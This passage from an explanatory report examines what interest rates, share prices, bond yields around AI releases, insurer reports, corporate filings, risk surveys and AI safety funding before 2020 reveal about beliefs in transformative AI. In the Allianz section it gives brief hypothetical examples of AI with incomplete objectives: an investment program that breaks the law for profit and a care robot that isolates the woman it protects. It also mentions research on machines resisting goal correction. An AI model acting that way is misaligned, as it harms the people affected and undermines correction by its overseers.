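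Expectations of growth may also have little effect on saving because an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people became, if an economy growing at 30 per cent a year kept inventing things they badly wanted. The argument in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also relies on the idea that growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that their prediction that expected growth raises interest rates fails if there are enough new goods, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. Rates would still rise if people expected extinction.

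The distribution of wealth also affects interest rates, as two models by the economist Maresca show. In Maresca (2025), people who expect transformative AI compete to build up wealth before it arrives. They accept lower returns on their capital, but interest rates still face upward pressure well before any breakthrough. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca finds that the rate on safe loans falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. The gains can go to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. If the later model is more accurate, low yields before 2020 would be compatible with almost any belief about AI.

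### Why share prices are no easier to read

Share prices are hard to interpret as evidence of investors' beliefs about AI, even for companies with a direct stake in it, such as Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, and Nvidia, which sells the chips. Expectations of advanced AI can raise share prices only if investors think people will control it, because extinction would make every share worthless. A company's price could therefore rise because investors expect profits from AI, fall because they expect disaster, or stay flat because they expect both.

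Even good news about growth has an unclear effect. If a company's dividend *D* grows for ever at the same rate *g* as the economy, its share price is

$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

Growth raises *g*, but through the Ramsey rule it also raises *r*. Take a time preference of 3 per cent and no risk of extinction. With θ at 2, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 7 per cent and a price of 20 times the dividend. If growth rises to 3 per cent, the real rate rises to 9 and the price falls to about 17 times the dividend. With θ at 0.5, the same extra growth raises the price from 50 to 67 times the dividend. Faster growth therefore lowers share prices when θ is above 1 and raises them when it is below 1, and economists disagree about which is right. (The draft paper by Chow and colleagues gives the condition the wrong way round in one sentence, although the example that follows is correct.)

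A permanent extinction hazard of 0.06 per cent a year would raise only *r*. In the example where the price starts at 20 times the dividend, it would fall by about 1 per cent, and shares often move that much in a day.

Share prices may also fail to reflect beliefs about AI. Before 2020 OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and in 2019 it capped the profits its investors could earn. DeepMind was a small part of Alphabet, whose share price depended mainly on advertising. Chow and colleagues add that a government might seize a transformative technology.

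Fear of AI can even push technology shares up. Chen (2026), a Federal Reserve economist, describes wondering whether AI would replace his whole job. He reasoned that technology companies would probably gain if that happened, so owning their shares would partly make up for his lost income. If many people bought shares for that reason, rising prices would be a sign of worry. The long rise in technology shares during the 2010s therefore doesn't show whether investors were hopeful about AI, afraid of it, or buying for other reasons, such as the growth of smartphones.

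### Nordhaus's signs of a singularity

In a 2015 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy had already begun to accelerate, rather than studying investors' expectations. In his model, if computers can easily replace other inputs, such as labour, cheaper computing takes over more and more of production and growth speeds up without limit. Otherwise, the scarce inputs hold growth back, as a restaurant with unlimited computing power still needs cooks.

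An economy on the second path should show faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital, among other signs. Nordhaus found some of these signs, including capital's rising share, but most of his tests came out negative. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

Nordhaus's tests have an advantage over bond yields because they do not require investors to have thought about AI. But they can detect a singularity only if it approaches gradually. If machines had little effect on production until they could do nearly every job, productivity figures would look normal until shortly before the change. Chow and colleagues also note that the model rests on one of many sets of assumptions that economists have tried. Nordhaus defines a singularity in terms of output, so even a positive result would not have shown whether the machines were dangerous.

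### Bond yields around AI releases

The theory predicts that yields will rise when investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether yields moved at all in the days around the release of new AI models. In the first version of their paper, which covered 15 dates in 2023 and 2024, yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 12 basis points and stayed down for at least 15 trading days.

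They later extended the study to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 and renamed it *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* To check that the result was not luck, they picked 30 other dates at random, with the same number in each year, and measured the change in yields around them. They repeated this 5,000 times, and few of the random sets produced a fall as large as the real one. After correcting for having tested many kinds of bond, they found that a result this strong would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time when they looked at 15 trading days on each side of a release. With 30 days on each side, it would arise by chance 13 per cent of the time, which most researchers would not count as significant.

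They then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when the forecast moved earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13. Investors apparently reacted to good news about AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues' argument suggests.

Under a simple model, the average release made investors either expect 0.049 percentage points less growth a year or lower their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points. The second figure is hard to believe as the whole explanation, because it is larger than the 0.06 percentage points of yearly risk implied by a 5 per cent chance of extinction over 80 years. Thirty such releases would lower the yearly chance by nearly 3 percentage points, so investors would have had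 to start with a yearly chance of at least 3 per cent, unless it rose again between releases.

Andrews and Farboodi also checked this by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds of the same length. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, the ratio moved for longer bonds, though the statistical evidence was modest. A lower perceived chance of extinction or bliss therefore cannot explain the whole fall.

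Other explanations don't require anyone's fear to change. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Good news about AI may also improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, though the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. Neither the main US share index nor Nvidia's share price responded clearly, despite Nvidia's obvious stake in the news.

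The releases all came after ChatGPT had made AI famous, so investors' reactions to them are weak evidence about what investors thought in 2015. But if good news about AI can lower yields in one of the world's most heavily traded markets, as the study suggests, then the low yields of that decade do not by themselves show that investors expected little from AI.

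## Insurance, company disclosures and official risk rankings

Between 2015 and 2019, insurers, technology companies and international organisations wrote down which AI risks concerned them, which is more direct evidence of beliefs about AI than bond prices. They wrote mostly about ordinary liability, such as who pays when a driverless car hits someone. They said very little about losing control of advanced AI, often for reasons unrelated to how likely they thought it was.

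### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer can cover a risk if four conditions hold. It can estimate how often losses happen, no single loss is too large for it to pay, the losses are mostly independent of each other, and both the insurer and someone to claim will still exist afterwards. If a loss has a yearly chance *p* and costs *L*, the premium is roughly

$$\text{premium} = pL + \text{running costs} + \text{a margin for risk}$$

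House fires meet all four conditions. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses for 200,000 dollars each, and each house has a 1 per cent chance of burning down in a year. The insurer should expect about 100 fires a year. If the fires are independent, there will hardly ever be more than 130, so 26 million dollars is enough to pay the claims. If instead all the houses burn together or not at all, the average is still 100 fires a year, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing 2 billion dollars.

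Ordinary AI liability meets most of the conditions for insurability. Once driverless cars are common, insurers can count their crashes, and each crash has a limited cost. But the crashes may not be independent, because one programming error can affect every car that runs the same software.

Loss of control over advanced AI does not meet the first condition, because it has never happened. The first sixty years of AI provide little evidence about the risk, since no machine of that period could have taken control of anything significant.

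A catastrophe that killed one person in ten would strike insurers' customers all at once and would probably bankrupt most insurers. After the far smaller attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism until the American government agreed to share the losses.

Extinction fails the last condition because nobody would be left to claim on a policy, or to collect on a bet. A life insurer certain that AI would kill everyone in 2050 would therefore have no reason to charge more for that risk or to exclude it. The absence of a premium for extinction is almost no evidence of whether insurers believed in the risk.

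### What insurers published

Insurers' views on advanced AI are clearer from their reports than from their premiums. The corporate arm of the German insurer Allianz published *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence* in March 2018. The report contrasted the "weak" AI then in use, such as chatbots, with "strong" AI, a hypothetical machine that behaves at least as skilfully and flexibly as a person. It listed five areas of concern about strong AI: public access to the software, safety, accountability, liability and ethics.

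Allianz cited Stuart Russell on the problem of aligning a machine's goals with people's, and gave two examples. An investment program that behaved well in tests with only a few assets might break the law in the real world because crime is more profitable. A care robot that has to protect a frail woman from falls might stop her leaving her flat, leaving her isolated and depressed. Both programs pursue incomplete objectives, as Russell feared, but neither resists being switched off, and the harm is on a scale that an insurer can handle.

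Allianz wrote that strong AI was "expected on the market around 2040", citing Müller and Bostrom's poll. This overstates the result, because 2040 was the median date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing, not a date by which they expected it to be on sale.

Allianz gave loss figures only for risks from ordinary computing, such as more than $50 billion for a major global cyber-attack and $850 million for a half-day failure at a cloud provider. It expected insurers to adapt their existing liability, casualty, health and life policies to AI, but it did not price the risk from strong AI. It also suggested that an expert agency certify AI products. Sellers of certified products would have limited liability, while sellers of uncertified ones would be liable even if they had not been careless.

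Lloyd's, the London insurance market, was more sceptical about advanced AI in *Taking control* (2019), a report it produced with the University of Surrey. The report named four areas of risk: transparency and trust, ethics, liability, and security. It also discussed how AI might affect several kinds of insurance, including cover for product recalls, motor accidents, medical malpractice, employee fraud and political violence.

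Lloyd's expected wider use of speech and image recognition in the short term, driverless cars in the medium term, and machines intellectually indistinguishable from people in the longer term, but it gave no dates for these periods. It placed AI that could reason beyond human capacity "firmly within the realms of science fiction", though it saw no reason to doubt that a computer could one day simulate a system as complex as the brain. It gave one sentence to warnings by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk about risks to humanity. It then described four areas of risk, which mostly concerned biased data, unexplained decisions, lawsuits and hackers.

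Lloyd's did raise the possibility of an exclusion for an ordinary harm, writing that a medical malpractice policy could easily exclude a claim if an AI system was clearly to blame for a patient's injury. Liability could be much harder to determine if a doctor had used the system as an aid or had set it up badly. Lloyd's also described a 2018 British law under which the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. Parliament passed this law so that victims would not have to sue car companies, not out of fear of advanced AI.

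Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, asks its staff to report early signs of new dangers and publishes the results every year. *SONAR* (2019) lists the 23 themes that the company had rated high-impact since 2015. Only one, from 2018, is mainly about AI, and it concerns algorithms that are opaque, biased or misled. The 2019 edition had a new theme on AI in healthcare, but Swiss Re did not rate it high-impact. The only theme on the list with "existential" in its title is about climate change and health.

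Swiss Re sorted its themes by whether they were likely to cause losses within three years or later. This suits an industry that renews many of its policies every year. A motor insurer that expects dangerous machines in 2040 need not charge for them in 2019, because it can raise its prices or withdraw cover in 2039. Insurers could therefore have shared the researchers' timelines and worries without changing their policies.

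Allianz also surveys risk specialists about threats to business. In 2018, its 1,911 respondents ranked the impact of AI and other new technology seventh, ahead of political risk and climate change. Allianz (2020) reported in January 2020 that respondents considered AI the new technology with the greatest potential for future risk. But the survey was about business, so respondents could have chosen AI because they feared hacking or lawsuits.

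### Warnings to investors

American law requires listed companies to tell investors about the main factors that make their shares risky. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2018), its annual report to the regulator, devotes about twelve pages to these factors. CRN's *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business* reported that the company had never before discussed AI in such detail among its risk factors.

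Microsoft warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that data might be insufficient or biased. It said that bad data practices, by Microsoft or others, could make people less willing to accept AI, and that the company could then suffer competitive harm, legal liability and damage to its reputation. It added that some uses of AI might be controversial because of their effects on human rights and privacy.

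About six months later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, also warned in its *Form 10-K* (2019), as quoted by InsideHook, that products using AI "can raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". These challenges could harm its brands, demand for its products and its revenue.

Both warnings are about harm to the company. Neither mentions machines escaping human control, although "other challenges" could include it. Yet Alphabet's leaders knew about the wider debate. A letter in Alphabet's 2017 annual report described AI safety as ranging from "fears of sci-fi style sentience" to testing self-driving cars, and listed Chris Olah's 2016 blog post on the subject among the company's safety initiatives. The phrase "sci-fi style" suggests that the writer did not take such fears very seriously. The description also leaves out Russell's argument, which does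 not depend on machines being conscious.

Much of the difference between the letter and the filing comes from the law, which requires a company to disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. A lawsuit over a biased product could make Microsoft's shares a worse investment than a competitor's, but human extinction would make all shares worthless, so a warning about it would not help investors choose between them.

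Lawyers also have a reason to list dangers that managers think unlikely. Since 1995, American law has given companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. A warning is easy to add, and once one large company has included it, lawyers elsewhere may find it hard to justify leaving it out. The appearance of AI in these filings is therefore good evidence that ordinary AI liability had become a normal legal concern by 2019, but a poor measure of how worried managers were.

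### The World Economic Forum's surveys

The World Economic Forum, a private organisation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, publishes a *Global Risks Report* every January. For each edition from 2015 to 2019, roughly 750 to 1,000 people from business, government, universities and civil society scored about thirty risks for likelihood and impact over the next ten years. The Forum then averaged the scores.

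AI did not have its own entry. In 2015 it was one example in an entry on the misuse of technologies, along with 3D printing, geo-engineering (deliberately altering the climate) and synthetic biology. From 2016 the entry covered the "adverse consequences of technological advances", intended or unintended. That wording could include loss of control over AI or a failed geo-engineering project, so the scores do not measure what respondents thought about AI specifically.

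The entry never reached the top five for likelihood or impact in those years. From 2017 to 2019, respondents considered extreme weather the most likely risk and weapons of mass destruction the most damaging. Among technological risks, they were more concerned about cyber-attacks and data theft, which both ranked among the five most likely risks in 2018 and 2019.

But when the Forum asked about AI more directly, for its 2017 report, respondents judged that of twelve emerging technologies, AI and robotics had the greatest potential for negative consequences over the next decade. The other technologies included 3D printing and blockchain, so the result does not show that respondents feared AI more than nuclear war.

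Fear of extinction is also hard to detect from average scores. Suppose 95 of 100 respondents give a risk 3 out of 5 for impact, and the other five, who think it could kill everyone, give it 5. The average is 3.1, only 0.1 higher than if nobody feared extinction. Because 5 is the maximum, those five respondents cannot rate the risk above a severe recession if they would give the recession 5 too. The ten-year horizon makes their view even harder to detect, because someone who expected HLMI in 2060 and thought it would probably be fatal could honestly rate the danger before 2029 as very low.

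### From zero to 10 per cent

In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a private Swedish foundation, published *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation*, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. They looked for risks with a possible "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They estimated a 0 to 10 per cent probability that AI would cause this within 100 years, compared with 0.01 per cent for synthetic biology, 0.005 per cent for nuclear war and 0.00013 per cent for a major asteroid impact.

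Pamlin and Armstrong reviewed the literature and discussed which risks to include at two workshops, one with risk researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and one with people from the financial sector in London. They offered their probabilities as a first attempt that others could improve. They could draw on astronomers' estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but AI had no comparable record of past events, so its range rests on judgement about whether anyone will build such machines and whether people could control them.

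The range, from zero to 10 per cent, is compatible with almost every position in the debate. At the bottom, AI is less dangerous than any asteroid, and at the top it is a thousand times as dangerous as synthetic biology. The range does not indicate which end is more plausible. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the true risk is zero, and otherwise believes it is 10 per cent, should put the overall risk at 1 per cent, while someone with the opposite confidence should put it at 9 per cent. By the report's figures, even the first person would consider AI a far greater threat than nuclear war, but only because she accepts a one-in-ten chance that the top of the range is right.

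The report is also not independent of the earlier evidence. Armstrong worked under Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Allianz took its date for strong AI from Bostrom's poll with Müller. Treating the poll, the insurer's date and the foundation's range as three separate warnings would therefore count some of the same people's opinions more than once.

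## Money spent on AI safety research

In 2016, people spent about $6.6 million on research into the dangers of advanced AI, according to the usual estimate. A few donors and companies paid for almost all of it, so the amount reflects how much they cared about the problem and is a poor guide to what anyone else thought.

### Adding up the budgets

Seb Farquhar made the estimate in February 2017 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) describes his method. He listed organisations that said they worked on AI safety, or that people in the field had told him about, and looked up their budgets. When only part of an organisation's work was about AI safety, he estimated that part from its projects.

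Companies do not publish what their safety teams cost. Farquhar asked around to find out how much time their researchers spent on safety, and assumed that a full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads. His total for a year is therefore

$$S = \sum_i s_i B_i + 300{,}000 \times n$$

where $B_i$ is the budget of organisation *i*, $s_i$ is the share of its work that concerns AI safety, and *n* is the number of full-time safety researchers at companies.

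For 2016, he estimated that OpenAI spent $450,000 on safety work, the cost of one and a half researchers, although its funders had committed $1 billion to the laboratory. He estimated that DeepMind spent $1 million, enough for three or four people for a full year. But most of them joined at the end of 2016, so DeepMind probably spent less. If its team cost $400,000, as he estimated for 2015, the total for the field falls to about $6 million. If company researchers cost twice as much as he assumed, the total rises to about $8.2 million.

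Farquhar also tried to count money when people did the work, not when a donor announced a grant. This makes a big difference in such a small field. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, awarded $6.5 million in 2015. He assumed that the recipients spent none of it that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to a new centre at Berkeley, which had barely begun to spend it by December. If he had counted both awards in full when the donors made them, the total for each year would have been just under $10 million, and the growth between 2015 and 2016 would have disappeared.

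| Spending ($ millions) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy (how society should handle advanced AI) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and training in rational thinking | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
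| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

(Farquhar also gives $10.5 million for 2017. That figure includes a guess of $1 million for rationality training, which still leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. He called all his numbers for 2017 a very loose guess.)

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all AI safety research. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, and spending had nearly quadrupled.

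Research probably grew more slowly than spending. Several leading researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and Farquhar thought that a lightly funded researcher could cost about ten times as much after such a move. Someone who had cost $30,000 a year would add $270,000 to annual spending without doing any more work.

### Three hundred applications

The jump in spending in 2016 began with Elon Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. Musk said he gave the money because leading AI researchers were saying that safety was important and he agreed with them (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). He meant the people who had signed the open letter, so his donation is not independent evidence of what researchers believed, and he may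 have read more alarm into their signatures than many of them intended.

Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and according to Coefficient Giving they asked for almost $100 million in total. The institute chose 37 of them, planned to give them about $7 million, and kept $4 million of Musk's money for later. It eventually awarded $6.5 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported that the largest grant was $1.5 million. The other 36 averaged about $140,000 for up to three years, which is not enough to employ one full-time researcher at a company for six months.

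Some projects directly addressed the risk of losing control of advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, planned to build simplified models of machines that have no incentive to resist when programmers correct their goals. Other teams wanted to hold a one-day summit in Washington on AI and jobs, or to make programming tools better at inferring what their users meant, so applicants could win this money without being worried about superintelligence.

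Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grant round. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk had limited his contribution to $6 million, which would have left promising proposals unfunded. With the extra money, the round could fund every proposal that the review panel considered among the strongest.

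Applicants asked for $100 million, but the panel and the foundation found only about $7 million worth of projects they were keen to support. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute had led them to expect. This suggests that a shortage of good projects, as well as a shortage of money, limited spending.

But the small budget may have reduced the number of good projects. The institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing, and its staff thought the long application forms were hard to justify for such small grants. Some applicants from leading institutions did withdraw strong proposals, and the winning projects included little work on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. A donor offering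 ten times as much might have found many more proposals worth funding.

### Whose money it was

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, led by Stuart Russell. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant to the field up to then. By October it had given the field about $7.5 million in total, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Nearly nine-tenths of that went to Russell's centre and the 2015 grant round.

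Farquhar's figures can also be sorted by who paid for the work in 2016:

| Source of the money | $ millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 grant round (Musk and Open Philanthropy) | About 2.4 | 37% |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's own budget | 1.75 | 27% |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 1.60 | 24% |
| Future of Humanity Institute's other funds | 0.70 | 11% |
| Everyone else | About 0.1 | 2% |

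(The first row is 37 per cent of $6.5 million.) Musk provided about five-sixths of the money planned for the grant round, or roughly $2 million of the 2016 spending. If he had not given it and nobody else had stepped in, the total would have been about $4.6 million, a rise of 39 per cent that year instead of a doubling. Open Philanthropy thought that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, so his effect was probably a little smaller.

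All but about $50,000 of the $1.22 million for technical research at universities came from the grant round, which Musk and Open Philanthropy funded. The £1 million for research centres at Oxford and Cambridge also came from these two donors, through the Future of Life Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Since the universities supplied the researchers but little or none of this money, the spending is weak evidence that academic institutions had begun to take the danger seriously.

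Governments gave very little money to AI safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in a 2016 post about its plans that some government funders were interested but seemed heavily constrained. He knew of no private funder besides Musk on a similar scale.

The donors and the people they funded also knew each other well. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had submitted two proposals, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then ran the foundation. The institute's previous head had gone to work at GiveWell. A panel of outside experts chose the winning proposals, and such ties are normal in a new field, but they make it harder to treat the grants as an independent judgement of the danger. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

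### After 2017

Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for 2018. For 2019, *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts spending at $40 million, about six times Farquhar's total for 2016. The charity took Open Philanthropy's average yearly grants from 2017 to 2019 and added a guess for other donors in the effective altruism movement.

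The two figures measure different things. The 2019 estimate leaves out what companies spent on their own safety teams, which made up about a quarter of the 2016 total. It also counts grants when the donor made them, and averages them over three years because they are so uneven. A grant of $30 million in 2017 would add $10 million to the 2019 estimate, even if the recipient had already spent all of it or had not spent any. Spending clearly rose after 2016, but these figures don't show whether it rose fourfold or eightfold.

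The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that in a more recent year the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI, according to DT Next. That is about 15 times the 2016 figure, but this comparison is also rough because he worked from databases of grants.

### 0.13 per cent or 3.4 per cent

People who think the world neglected AI safety often compare spending on it with spending on AI. The result depends heavily on what one counts as spending on AI. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* gives two figures for 2016. Investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups worldwide, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) expected to spend $194.9 million on Information and Intelligent Systems, the part of its computer science budget that includes AI. Dividing Farquhar's total by each gives

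$$\frac{6.56}{5000} \approx 0.13\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{6.56}{194.9} \approx 3.4\%$$

The second ratio is about 26 times the first, and it makes safety look like a small but established branch of research rather than a negligible one.

Most of the $5 billion is not research money. It includes investment in companies that apply existing AI to advertising or healthcare, and start-ups also spend their investors' money on offices and sales staff, often over several years. But it leaves out what Google, Facebook and other large companies spent on their own laboratories, which would make the safety share even smaller. The figure comes from the research firm CB Insights, whose data AI Impacts did not check.

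Only some of the research that the NSF budget pays for is on AI. The budget covers Robust Intelligence and two other programmes, one on how people interact with computers and one on managing information. If Robust Intelligence received a third of the money, or $65 million, Farquhar's total would be 10 per cent of that share. But his total covers the whole world and includes companies, while the NSF is one American agency. A fairer comparison would count only the technical research at universities, which comes to 0.6 per cent of the NSF budget, or about 2 per cent of the estimated share for Robust Intelligence.

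Safety spending doubled, while investment in start-ups grew by about 60 per cent in 2016 and the NSF budget hardly changed.

| Safety spending as a share of | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI start-ups | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| The NSF budget that includes AI | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The start-up ratio, where safety barely gained ground, is more relevant to the fear that companies will build advanced AI before anyone knows how to control it. For judging whether researchers were ignoring the subject, the NSF ratio is better, despite its faults. Neither ratio shows how much spending on safety would have been enough. Low relative spending also doesn't prove indifference to the risk, just as a city can spend far less on its fire brigade than on its buildings while its residents still care about fire.

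### Why worried people spent so little

Low spending on AI safety research before 2020 is weak evidence of low concern, because many worried people had no money to spend on it and knew of nothing useful to fund. Most of the researchers in the surveys were academics or students who depended on grants.

Even people with money found it hard to spend on AI safety research. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he saw few "shovel-ready" opportunities, meaning grants his staff could approve without much work, and that senior staff time was scarcer than money. Most people at AI risk organisations had little experience of mainstream machine learning, and people with that experience had little incentive to work on risk. The largest group in the field, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016.

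The organisations were more inclined to blame a lack of money. Gaensbauer (2016), in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was planning a yearly budget of about $1.8 million, though its director had ideas for using up to $6 million. Gaensbauer guessed that the whole field could have made good use of $10 million to $25 million in 2016. A commenter doubted that so many good projects lacked money, since Open Philanthropy could have given more to the 2015 round if it had seen more grants worth making. Even if Gaensbauer was right, the field could have used at most about four times what it spent. That would have raised the 0.13 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so much of the gap between safety and commercial AI spending would have remained however worried the donors were.

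Musk's gift may also have discouraged other people from giving. Gaensbauer quotes a donor who became cautious about funding work on existential risk after the $10 million arrived, because he thought good uses for more money would be harder to find. The donor wanted to see what came of the gift first.

Donors also doubted that early research would help. In 2015 Open Philanthropy warned that early efforts might prove redundant if other people did the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand. Karnofsky had once given a lot of weight to the argument that advanced AI would be too different from existing systems for current research to matter. He changed his mind partly because he came to think there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and partly because researchers had shown him technical problems that seemed worth working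 on whenever it arrived.

These doubts affect spending as much as beliefs about danger do. Suppose a donor puts the chance of catastrophe at *p* and expects a grant to remove a fraction *f* of that risk. The grant then lowers the chance of catastrophe by

$$\Delta = p \times f$$

Two donors can disagree tenfold about the risk and still have reason to give the same amount. A donor who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects a grant to remove one ten-thousandth of it should value the grant as much as a donor who puts the risk at 1 per cent and expects the grant to remove one-thousandth of it.

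High spending on AI safety does not prove that a funder was pessimistic about AI. Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on balance, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident did not have "a high overall likelihood". He made AI a priority because the stakes were so large and so few other donors were interested.

The effective altruism movement had plenty of money, and many of its members were worried about AI. But AI received only about 10 per cent of the movement's spending in 2019, against 44 per cent for global health, according to 80,000 Hours. Counting labour as well as money raises AI's share to 13 per cent. In a 2020 survey at a meeting of leading members, who had the most influence over this money, respondents thought that AI should get 28 per cent, about twice the share it had. Many of them worked for organisations focused on the long-term future,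 so they were probably keener on AI than most members. 80,000 Hours suggests that the gap existed partly because global health charities already had programmes ready to expand, while people working on AI and similar problems were still building organisations and deciding what to support.

Conversations that Open Philanthropy held in early 2016 suggest another reason. Its staff asked 35 AI researchers to discuss the risks, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke to 25 of them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 seemed to support the foundation's aims but had not thought much about the subject. Such researchers might call the problem important in a survey but never apply for a grant to work on it.

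### Safety in the survey and safety in the budget

Farquhar's $6.6 million figure covers a narrower range of work than the 2016 survey in which 48 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The survey also counted work such as formal verification and making algorithms easier to interpret. Farquhar set out to count organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and left out people who studied verification, transparency or control for other reasons. The two figures therefore do not show that spending fell far short of what the field wanted.

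In practice, what he counted as AI safety research depended partly on who funded it. He included a Carnegie Mellon University project on making AI systems explain their decisions because the Future of Life Institute had paid for it. If the NSF had funded the same work as ordinary computer science, he would probably have left it out.

The excluded research could easily have cost more than everything he counted. If just 10 per cent of the NSF's budget for Information and Intelligent Systems funded work that fitted the survey's definition, that work alone received about $19 million, nearly three times his worldwide total of $6.6 million. A respondent who wanted more research on interpretable algorithms may therefore have wanted to increase a much larger sum, and may have had no opinion on whether Musk and Open Philanthropy should spend more on superintelligence.
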